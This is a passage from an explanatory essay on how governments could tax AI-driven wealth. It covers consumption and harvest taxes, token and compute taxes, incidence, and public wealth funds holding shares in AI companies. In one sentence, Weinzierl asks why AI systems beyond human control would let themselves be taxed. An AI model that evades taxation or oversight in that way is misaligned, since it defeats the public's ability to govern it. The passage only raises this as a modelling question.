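A sound argument may still fail to persuade voters. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied top income and inheritance tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the first chapter of their book *Taxing the Rich*, they report that giving everyone the vote did not by itself lead to high rates, and that there is only very weak evidence that governments raised rates in response to inequality.

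Mass war had a much larger effect. According to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, countries that raised mass armies for the First World War adopted top income tax rates above 70%, and some went above 90% in the Second. The need for money doesn't explain this well, because the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the pair's earlier article on inheritance tax, also found very strong evidence for the effect of mass mobilisation and little for the effect of the vote.

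Scheve and Stasavage attribute the pattern to unequal sacrifice. Governments conscripted men but not capital, and owners profited from wartime demand. Britain's Labour Party called for a matching "conscription of wealth." Even people who normally wanted the same tax rate for everyone could accept higher taxes on the rich as compensation. After the wars this argument lost its force, and the rates eventually fell.

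Fairness may be only part of the reason mass wars raised taxes on the rich, since a government that needs a mass army also depends on ordinary people's cooperation. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2021) argues that these wars raised such taxes only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. AI owners have ample resources, as the California campaign showed.

The wartime argument worked because people could see that the government had treated them unequally. Most claims to AI wealth don't rest on unequal treatment by the government. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, argues in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026) that AI could concentrate wealth and create a "permanent underclass". If Scheve and Stasavage are right, inequality alone will probably not persuade enough voters to support a tax. People have warned of rule by the rich for just as long, and those warnings didn't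 make governments respond reliably to inequality either.

Displaced workers do make a sacrifice, but employers usually impose it. Subsidies come directly from the government, but voters who think they are unfair can ask for their repeal, as Michel does.

The claim based on training data could be the closest to the wartime argument. If courts or legislators let companies use everyone's work for free because the public benefits, the government would be asking authors for a sacrifice while leaving the profits to owners, much as it once conscripted soldiers but not capital. Anthropic's fair use defence would then be a reason to tax Anthropic. The argument would be even stronger for a translator replaced by a model trained on her own translations. But losing a licence fee is a tiny sacrifice compared with fighting in a war, so the argument would probably support far lower taxes than those of the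 1940s.

Scheve and Stasavage expect taxes on the rich to rise at most moderately in peacetime. They suggest that supporters of higher taxes appeal to equal treatment where the very rich pay a lower rate than the merely well off. That argument applies to AI fortunes, because an engineer pays income tax on a salary every year, while a founder pays none on the rising value of unsold shares. Michel replies that such differences are mostly a matter of timing. That is true only if the tax is eventually due, and in the United States no one ever pays income tax on the gain in shares that an owner keeps until death.

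## Which taxes could capture income from AI

Governments get much of their money from taxes on work. If income moved from wages to profit, they would collect less just as more people needed help. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) estimates that taxes on labour supply about three quarters of US federal revenue. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* gives 84%, but that figure appears to count all personal income tax, including tax on dividends and investment gains. Britain depends less on taxing work, with income tax and national insurance supplying 42% of its tax revenue.

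AI companies currently pay little tax that could replace this money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit, according to Ramzanali. Larger technology companies are profitable, but Alphabet's effective rate is 7.9% and Microsoft's is 2.4%, compared with an official rate of 21%.

Across the rich countries of the OECD, taxes make up about 35% of the cost of employing an average single worker, according to The AI Daily Brief. Suppose a company replaces a worker who cost it $100,000 with AI, and all of that becomes profit. If the company paid Alphabet's tax rate of 7.9%, tax revenue would fall from $35,000 to $7,900, plus whatever the shareholders paid on their gains.

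### Why governments couldn't just tax wages more

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise. If w is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay, then

maximum revenue as a share of output = w / (1 + e × w)

The tax rate that raises this much is 1 / (1 + e × w). With e at 0.5, the results are:

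| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American governments collect about 25% of output in tax. If labour's share of output fell to 30%, they would have to tax wages at more than 80% to collect the same fraction from wages alone. At 10%, even a 100% tax would not raise enough. A smaller fraction of a much larger economy could still be more money, but people tend to judge their incomes against other people's, so governments would probably want to redistribute more as the income gap grew.

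### Stage one: machines work and people consume

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy makes. They argue that the main tax in this stage should be on consumption, and that the government should divide the revenue equally among everyone.

A consumption tax also reaches wealth people already have. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in savings and the government adds a 25% tax to everything she buys. Her savings now buy $80,000 of goods, as if the government had taken 20% of them. In general, a consumption tax at rate c works like a tax of c/(1 + c) on both wages and existing wealth.

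A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, though. If she waits a year and earns 5%, she can buy $84,000 of goods, so she still gets 5% for waiting. If the government instead took half of her interest, she would get only 2.5%. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer consumption taxes to taxes on the normal return to capital (the return that just repays savers for waiting and risk). In their model, a government can always make somebody better off and nobody worse off by replacing a tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax. That result assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that nobody's earning ability changes over time, so it applies less well to a real economy.

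The usual reason for keeping taxes moderate is that high taxes make people work less. This reason mostly disappears once hardly anyone earns a wage, so the best consumption tax in the model is the highest one the government can enforce. For comparison, a consumption tax of about 37.5% would replace every tax Americans pay now.

Evasion would limit how high a consumption tax could go. Home production would also limit it, because the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed. Governments could respond by charging different rates on different goods. If they still couldn't raise enough, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on the normal return to capital.

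Businesses would be exempt from the tax or would get it back. Suppose an accounting firm replaces its staff with AI and still charges a household $1,000. A 10% tax on the household's bill raises $100 whether people or machines did the accounts. If the government also taxed the AI the firm used, it would tax part of the same $1,000 twice and discourage firms from using a cheaper method.

A consumption tax is slow to reach the largest fortunes. A founder with $20 billion who spends $50 million a year, including a 25% tax, pays $10 million, or 0.05% of the fortune. In the model the delay doesn't matter, since the government collects its share whenever someone spends the money. But the founder controls the capital in the meantime. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax wastes nothing in such an economy, but point out that it would still let ownership become completely concentrated.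 Rich people could also put off spending until a later government cut the rate.

Governments could also tax rents heavily without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood's examples are land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. But according to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax larger than the rent on a piece of land would make it worthless to its owner. Monopoly profits in AI could become a much larger source of revenue.

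Rent is hard to separate from the normal return in practice. Korinek and Lockwood find that if a government has to tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be without any rent, because the part of the tax that falls on rent does no damage.

### Stage two: AI systems consume too

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more infrastructure. A consumption tax would miss most of this output. Korinek and Lockwood therefore compare AI's capital to a forest, where people can harvest more now or leave more to grow.

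In the simplest version, one AI system owns all the capital. It spends a fixed fraction on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and people live entirely on the tax. Suppose that before tax the capital is multiplied by g every year, and that the government takes a fraction t of the total. Starting from K, the revenue n years after the first collection is

revenue = t × (1 - t)^n × g^(n+1) × K

Assume that each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount to people, and that they give next year's wellbeing a weight of β compared with this year's. Adding up the value of all future revenue leaves two terms that depend on the tax rate:

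ln(t)/(1 - β) + β × ln(1 - t)/(1 - β)²

The sum is largest when t = 1 - β. If people value next year's wellbeing at 96% of this year's, the best tax is 4% a year. The best rate does not depend on the growth factor g, because faster growth raises the value of every tax rate by the same amount.

The table shows what three rates would raise from $1,000 of AI capital that grows by 20% a year before tax.

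| Yearly tax | Revenue in year 1 | Revenue in year 20 | Revenue in year 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $12 | $317 | $55,600 |
| 4% | $48 | $706 | $49,300 |
| 10% | $120 | $518 | $5,200 |

People who valued next year's wellbeing at only 90% of this year's would choose the 10% tax, although it leaves their grandchildren with far less.

The 4% depends on the assumption about doublings. If extra consumption loses its value faster than assumed as people get richer, it makes sense to take more now, while they are still poor. In one example from Korinek and Lockwood, with the same 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%. Under their formula for that case, the best rate would be about 31% if capital doubled every year.

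The same calculation applies if the owners are a few people who already have more than they could ever spend. A nonprofit running AI for everybody's benefit could also use the calculation, and would spend 4% of its resources on people each year.

### A more conventional view

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft of the paper, the economist Matthew Weinzierl agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow, but he doesn't think this would be much of a change. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers end up paying. Even the American income tax works somewhat like a consumption tax for most households, since it exempts many kinds of saving.

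He also notes that most governments already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. He attributes this to the role of taxes in making an economic system legitimate. A tax on owners might be worth having even if it reduced investment, because people might not accept a system that left AI owners' gains untaxed. Lost investment would also matter less in a world of abundance.

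Weinzierl would put more effort into helping displaced workers, perhaps through subsidies for work that is meaningful but badly paid. He is most sceptical about the second stage, and questions why AI systems would allow anyone to tax them if they were beyond human control. The model assumes that the AI pays the tax and doesn't change its behaviour to avoid it.

On the first point, the final version of the paper concedes that present tax systems may be fairly well prepared. It suggests that corporate income tax could later become the basis for taxing AI systems.

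### Six possible taxes

| Tax | What it applies to | Who probably pays | Ways to avoid it | Effect on investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots | Machines that do people's work | Firms that use them, then their customers | Redesign or relabel the machine | Discourages useful machines |
| Computing power | Chips, data centres or their electricity | Data centre owners at first, AI users later | Build in another country | Discourages data centres |
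| Tokens | The text that models process | Mostly AI users | Run a downloaded model | Small if businesses are exempt |
| Corporate profit | A company's income minus its costs | Shareholders, and workers if investment falls | Move profits abroad or borrow more | Small if companies can deduct investment at once |
| Capital gains | The rise in an asset's price, when the owner sells | Owners who sell | Keep the asset and borrow against it | Discourages selling as well as some investment |
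| Wealth | Everything a person owns, minus debts | Owners | Move away or understate private assets | Largest for investments with ordinary returns |

In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks what would count as one robot under a robot tax. A tax per machine would encourage factories to buy one large robot instead of three small ones, and it would not apply to software.

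Some supporters of a tax on machines that replace workers care less about revenue than about which machines people invent. Korinek and Lockwood describe research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which finds that such a tax can steer inventors towards machines that help workers. The tax stops having this effect once labour has lost most of its value, so this is an argument for introducing it early.

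Nobody knows in advance which machines will replace workers and which will help them. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), Choi and Connell show that any fixed AI tax does serious damage if the government guesses wrong. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. American hourly pay is still rising faster than prices, so a simple version of the rule would subsidise automation now. Wages also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

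**Computing power.** The economist Simon Johnson, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), calls a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that the tax would raise the cost of AI that complements workers as well as AI that replaces them. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save the tax for the second stage, because chips are productive capital.

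If a chip costs $10,000 to make, including a normal return, and sells for $40,000 because it has no good rival, a tax on the chipmaker's extra $30,000 of profit need not raise the price or reduce the number of chips made. At present, though, many American states exempt data centres from sales taxes.

**Tokens.** A token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, the paper that called for early AI taxes, proposes a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. Its abstract argues that governments could enforce the surcharge with existing infrastructure for overseeing computing power.

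A fixed tax per token would fall unevenly. A tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million, but add only 4% to the price of one that costs $25. Developers could also reduce the tax they owe by changing how their models divide up text, so that the same answer used fewer tokens.

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 6 August, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), avoids some of this. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on a new agency to create jobs. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company would pay tax on the value of the tokens it sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The jobs would be in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to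 fund jobs* (2026) also reports.

The bill has a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that uses one would owe the tax if it did so to reduce its workforce costs. That motive would be hard to prove if the company stopped hiring but never fired anyone. The tax rate would also rise with unemployment, so AI users could face higher taxes in a recession that AI had not caused.

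Representative Casar presents the tax as a way to stop "AI billionaires" from getting rich at workers' expense. But if AI companies compete hard on price, they will pass most of the tax on to customers, including businesses that use AI without replacing workers. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use for this reason, though that would also exempt the cases the bill targets.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, or about 1,700 words of plain text. Leahey (2026) calls this an odd choice, and it seems so because a model may do far more computing for a short mathematical proof than for a long, easy letter, and the proof may be worth far more.

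**Corporate profit.** Companies can now deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company spends $100 on a machine that will bring in $110 a year later. The deduction saves it $21 in tax, so the machine costs it $79. After paying 21% tax on the $110, it keeps $86.90, which is 10% more than $79 and the same return it would have earned without the tax. In effect, the government invested $21 and also earned 10%. If the machine brings in $200 instead, the government gets $42 back for its $21, so it shares in the rent.

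For equipment, the American corporate tax is already close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. One flaw is that companies can also deduct interest, so the tax can end up subsidizing investments made with borrowed money. Another is that a company without profits has to wait to use its deductions.

This also helps to explain the low tax rates at companies that are spending heavily on data centres. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that immediate deductions mostly postpone tax and only give machines the treatment that wages already get. The Tax Foundation adds that most long-lived assets still get worse treatment than wages. Both are right about deductions, but employers and workers also owe payroll tax on wages, and nobody owes it on a machine. A company can also postpone its tax for a long time if its investment keeps growing.

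An owner pays **capital gains tax** only when they sell. Suppose $100 of shares grows by 10% a year for 30 years and the tax rate is 20%. The owner would end up with about $1,006 if the government taxed the gain every year, but gets about $1,416 if it waits for the sale. Taxing only at the sale lowers the yearly return from 10% to about 9.2%, which is equivalent to taxing each year's gain at less than 8%. An owner who borrows against the shares and keeps them until death avoids the tax completely.

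Raising the capital gains tax rate would give owners more reason to delay selling their assets. A government that wanted to tax AI fortunes this way would probably also have to tax gains on unsold assets, either every year or when the owner dies.

A wealth tax applies to shares that owners haven't sold, but it takes a larger part of the return on ordinary investments than on very profitable ones. A yearly tax of 2% takes 40% of a 5% return and 10% of a 20% return. This difference matters less in the second stage, and the harvest tax is close to a 4% wealth tax on AI's capital. Until then, owners can dispute valuations or leave, as some did before California's vote.

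Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances. Around half of the money people leave is unspent because they died earlier than they had planned for, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than taxing the living would.

### Who ends up paying a tax on capital

Tax incidence means who a tax makes poorer, regardless of who sends in the payment. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital because they think only this would keep both income and power widely spread under full automation. They accept that the tax would be inefficient, and more so than it would be today. If machines can multiply without workers, a tax that lowers saving also lowers the growth rate itself.

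Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as people still have jobs. Savers need a certain return after tax. If they can't get it, they invest elsewhere or spend the money. Capital then becomes scarcer until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

Suppose a country has $300,000 of capital per worker. The capital earns 10%, or $30,000 per worker, and each worker earns $60,000. Owners can also get 10% abroad. If the country introduces a 20% tax on income from capital, investors will stay only if capital earns at least 12.5% before tax. The table ignores depreciation and assumes that workers own no capital. As before, s measures how easily machines replace workers.

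| | Wage | Tax revenue per worker | Worker's income if they get all the revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | $60,000 | None | $60,000 |
| Capital can't leave | $60,000 | $6,000 | $66,000 |
| Capital leaves freely, s = 1 | $53,700 | $5,400 | $59,000 |
| Capital leaves freely, s = 2 | $54,500 | $4,000 | $58,500 |

If capital can leave, workers lose even when they receive all the tax revenue. Albrecht argues that they lose more when machines can easily replace them, because more capital leaves. The last column shows this larger loss, but it comes from the smaller tax revenue, since the wage itself falls slightly less when s is 2.

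His warning becomes more serious as labour's share falls. If owners later receive $80,000 of every $100,000 and wages are $20,000, with s still at 2, the same tax would lower the wage to $11,100. The revenue would bring the worker's income back up to only about $15,100.

This assumes that capital can leave freely. Trammell and Patel expect it to become more mobile, because robot factories won't need to be near skilled workers. Fast growth would also make it easier for owners to shift their capital abroad without moving existing assets. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, or about seven months at a 100% return.

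Trammell and Patel propose that countries tax capital together. Albrecht points out that this would stop capital from moving but wouldn't make anyone save. How much that matters depends on who the savers are. A family choosing between a new car and an investment may save less if returns fall. A founder who already has more than they can spend will probably keep saving, and if most capital belongs to such people, the result could be closer to the second row of the table.

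A tax on rent, the profit beyond what investors need, falls entirely on a company's owners. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into an AI company and need a 10% return, or $1 billion a year. The company earns $5 billion a year because no rival has a model as good, so $4 billion is rent. If the government takes half of the rent, investors still get $3 billion, which is more than they need, so the company has no reason to invest less. It also has no reason to raise its prices, because the price that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it.

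A 50% tax on all the profit would raise $2.5 billion from this company and wouldn't drive its investors away either. But an ordinary project that earns 12% would earn 6% after tax, and nobody would fund it. The workers who would have used those machines would bear part of the cost.

So Albrecht's objection applies mainly to taxes on the normal return, while much of the AI wealth that people want to tax may be rent. Unlike rent from land, though, some of this rent can be moved abroad, because a company can transfer the rights to a model to a foreign subsidiary. A tax on sales to local customers is harder to escape this way, which is an advantage of consumption taxes, though customers may end up paying part of them.

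### What AI companies say they would accept

In a 13-page paper published in April 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on capital for tax revenue, through higher taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the richest, or on "sustained AI-driven returns" (Fortune, 2026). The paper also proposes exploring taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI gives the same reason that Korinek and Lockwood start from, warning that AI could erode the tax base for Social Security and Medicaid (Axios, *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario*, 2026).

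A tax on sustained AI-driven returns could come close to a tax on rent, depending on how legislators defined it. But OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas in the accompanying paper "intentionally early and exploratory", so they do not amount to support for a particular bill.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was similarly cautious in June. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. He doesn't propose either for now. A higher capital gains tax would cost founders little until they sold their shares.

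In 2025 Amodei had made a more specific proposal to Axios, a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. The AI Daily Brief reports that he called it "a reasonable solution" but admitted that it wasn't in his economic interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If sales continued at that pace, a 3% levy on all their revenue would raise about $3.2 billion a year, or less than $10 per American.

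Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry, and lists an excise tax on data centres' energy among progressives' suggestions. Senator Sanders's bill would collect shares instead of cash. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, calls on Congress to prohibit federal taxes that single out AI.

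The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

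## Public funds that hold shares in AI companies

A government can take shares in an AI company instead of cash. It then has a claim on the company's worldwide earnings, and it gains when the share price rises, without waiting for a founder to sell. A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, holds such shares for a country's citizens.

Several choices determine what the public gets from a fund like this:

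- It can buy its shares, receive them as a gift, or collect them as a tax.
- Its managers may vote the shares as they see fit, follow goals in a law, or not vote at all.
- It can pay out only the dividends it receives, or a fixed percentage of its value each year.
- It may or may not be free to sell. Selling raises cash but gives up votes and future income.

### Alaska and Norway

U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, proposes a fund for AI similar to Alaska's, which has saved part of the state's oil income for 50 years and pays residents a dividend every year. According to the bill, the dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

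The size of Alaska's dividend depends heavily on the state legislature. The state can draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators divide the money between dividends and public services. The fund holds about $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, so 5% is nearly $4.5 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of about 740,000 Alaskans takes about a sixth of that.

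Norway's fund pays no dividends to individuals. The government spends the money through its ordinary budget, under a guideline of about 3% of the fund's value in a normal year. Fortune (2026) notes that Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education.

Oil funds are an imperfect model for AI. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy cites in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, notes that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Shares in AI companies already belong to other owners. To address this difference, Sanders's bill declares AI a public resource on the grounds that developers trained it on humanity's work.

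Oil also differs from AI shares in practical ways. Oil brings in cash, which a government can invest in thousands of unrelated companies. Norway's fund does this, investing only outside Norway. Shares in an AI company may pay nothing for years, and a fund that never sells them can't spread its risk. Oil also stays in the ground if a company leaves, whereas engineers and models can move.

### The equity tax of Bearer-Friend and Polcz

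The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose an equity tax, which each AI company would pay by issuing new shares to the public. They leave the rate to legislators but don't want the public to have a controlling stake, so they would collect the tax only once. If a company paid a 5% tax every year, the public would own more than half of it after 14 years.

If a company has N shares and the public is to own a fraction f, the company has to issue

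new shares = N × f / (1 - f)

A 5% stake requires issuing about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, and a 50% stake requires issuing 100. The existing owners keep all their shares, but each share becomes a smaller part of the company, which economists call dilution.

Legislators would also have to choose what kind of shares to collect. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe several options:

- The company could issue the same mix of share classes that it already has. This is simple, but the public would get more votes in some companies than in others, and would own part of businesses unrelated to AI.
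- The company could move its AI business into a new subsidiary and give the public shares in that. The parent might then cheat the public by keeping the subsidiary's profits low. Google, for example, could pay its AI subsidiary $1 billion for technology that brings in $5 billion from search advertising.
- The law could create a new kind of share with fixed rights, such as a seat on the board.

The government could give the shares directly to people or keep them in a fund with an appointed or elected board. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that direct ownership would compensate people visibly but leave millions of small shareholders with little influence over a company, whereas a fund could vote as one large investor. The fund would keep its shares and borrow against them if it needed cash.

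### Sanders's bill

Sanders's bill would turn a version of this idea into law, at a much higher rate. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. The company would have to issue enough new shares to give the fund 50% of its stock. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company that gave the fund too few shares would owe 60%.

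The fund would receive half of every class of stock. At Anthropic, it would presumably get half of the Class T stock, which elects most of the board, and a second Class F share, so the founders could no longer use theirs to outvote everyone else. At OpenAI, where only the Foundation appoints directors, the result might depend on whether that power counts as part of the Foundation's stock.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve for five years, could not own AI shares, and would have to publish their votes every quarter.

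The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and "financial solvency". Its directors could pursue these goals even when doing so reduced profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

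With half of the votes, the fund could normally block a decision but not force one through. It could end up with more than half if a company bought back shares from other owners and the fund kept its own.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would have to approve the spending first, so the bill does not guarantee anyone a direct payment.

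### OpenAI's fund and the talks about a 5% stake

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund on 6 April 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the fund's money comes from, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

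Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that a public stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its stock. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give up a similar stake. The shares might go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children, or another vehicle.

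OpenAI may have its own reasons for the offer. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. The offer could also be insurance against Sanders, since giving away 5% of a company would be worthwhile for its owners if it lowered the chance of losing 50% by more than about ten percentage points.

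Other companies have promised less. Sanders's bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. It quotes Anthropic as saying such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". But Tom's Hardware reported in July that Anthropic, Google and Meta had given no sign of joining OpenAI's plan. The bill's quotation from Musk is about federal cheques and doesn't mention a fund.

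As of December 2026, none of the three proposals seems close to becoming law. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's equity tax remains an academic proposal. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as in committee, with weeks left before it lapses. OpenAI and the government don't appear to have reached an agreement after their talks. In February 2025, Trump ordered plans for a general sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one.

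| | Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of shares | A one-time tax | A tax, plus an equal number whenever the company issues more | Undecided, perhaps gifts from companies |
| Public's stake | Less than control | 50% | 5% in the reported talks |
| Who votes | The board of a fund, or individual owners | A commission of seven | Undecided |
| Payout | Cash, public services or shares in the fund | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Investment returns |
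| Selling shares | No, but the fund could borrow | Payouts can't require it | Undecided |

### What the funds could pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. If it paid out 5% a year, it would distribute $350 billion annually, or about $1,030 to each of 340 million people. Investors had valued OpenAI at $850 billion by the time of the talks, so a 5% stake in the company would be worth $42.5 billion. At the same payout rate, that stake would pay each person about $6 a year.

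The table applies the 5% rate to several possible holdings. It uses Anthropic's value of $1.1 trillion at its public offering and OpenAI's $1.25 trillion in November.

| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payout per person | If share prices halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of every company Sanders would tax | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $515 |
| Half of Anthropic and OpenAI | $1.2 trillion | $173 | $86 |
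| 5% of every company Sanders would tax | $700 billion | $103 | $51 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $9 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $6 | $3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore supply only about a sixth of Sanders's $7 trillion. His estimate implies that the companies he would tax are worth $14 trillion in total, so most of the money would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of larger technology companies.

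A crash would take a short time to fully reduce the limit on payouts, because the bill bases that limit on the fund's average value over the year. If share prices halved midway through a year and stayed there, the limit would be about $770 per person for that year and $515 for the next.

Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and families who relied on the payments would lose income.

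### Paying dividends from companies that pay none

Sanders expects the payouts to come from company dividends, though he has acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. Companies would have to pay dividends to private shareholders as well as the fund, so a 5% payout would cost Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $118 billion or so a year. At the third quarter's pace, their combined revenue is about $108 billion a year, before expenses such as staff and chips.

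The fund could sell shares instead. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake would shrink to about 18% after 20 years. That might still be a good deal if share prices rose quickly, but the public would gradually lose the votes that Sanders wants it to have. Roll Call reports, however, that the fund could not sell its shares at all. The U.S. Senate text is narrower and only bars payouts that would require a sale.

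Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that the fund borrow against its shares. This works well if the shares rise by more than the interest on the loans. But if Sanders's fund borrowed $350 billion a year at 4% interest and share prices stayed flat, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. If prices then halved, the fund would owe more than its shares were worth.

The most realistic option is probably for a fund to pay out little at first and more once the companies are profitable, which is also when people would need the money most if AI had replaced many jobs. That would be hard to reconcile with a promise of $1,000 a year from the start.

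### Would investors stop investing?

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right research group American Action Forum, argues that the bill would slow innovation, partly because company boards would have to serve political goals. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that even their milder tax would discourage some investment, but they think AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax and that some delay would do less harm than AI already does.

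The first payment would mostly take value from past investments, which owners can no longer undo. It would still affect future investors, because they would expect to lose half of any company that succeeded and bear the whole loss on any that failed. In the earlier example of ten $1 billion investments, investors needed the one survivor to be worth about $16 billion. If it was worth $50 billion, they would keep $25 billion after the tax, still enough to justify investing. But investors who expected one success in thirty needed about $48 billion, so they would no longer invest.

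The rule about later shares would do more damage. Suppose a company is worth $200 million, half of it belongs to the fund, and it wants to sell $50 million of new shares to pay for a data centre. It has to give the fund another $50 million of shares for nothing. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $250 million:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund | $100 million | $125 million |
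| Existing private owners | $100 million | $75 million |
| New investors | None | $50 million |

The existing owners lose $25 million if the $50 million data centre is worth what it cost, and they break even only if it turns out to be worth $100 million. The tax would therefore recur every time a company raised money from shareholders, although Sanders calls it one-time. Under this rule, OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 would have cost it another $122 billion of stock.

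Companies could avoid the problem by paying for projects out of profits or loans, but young companies often have no profits and can't borrow much. A better solution would be for the fund to buy its half of each new share issue at the same price as everyone else. The private owners would then break even on any project worth its cost, but the fund would need cash to buy the shares, which would leave less for payouts.

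The $200 million threshold creates another problem, because some companies would probably stop growing or split up to stay below it. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but if it took in $2 million more, its owners would lose half of their stake. A rate that rose gradually with receipts would remove most of that incentive, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates as an option.

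### Moving abroad

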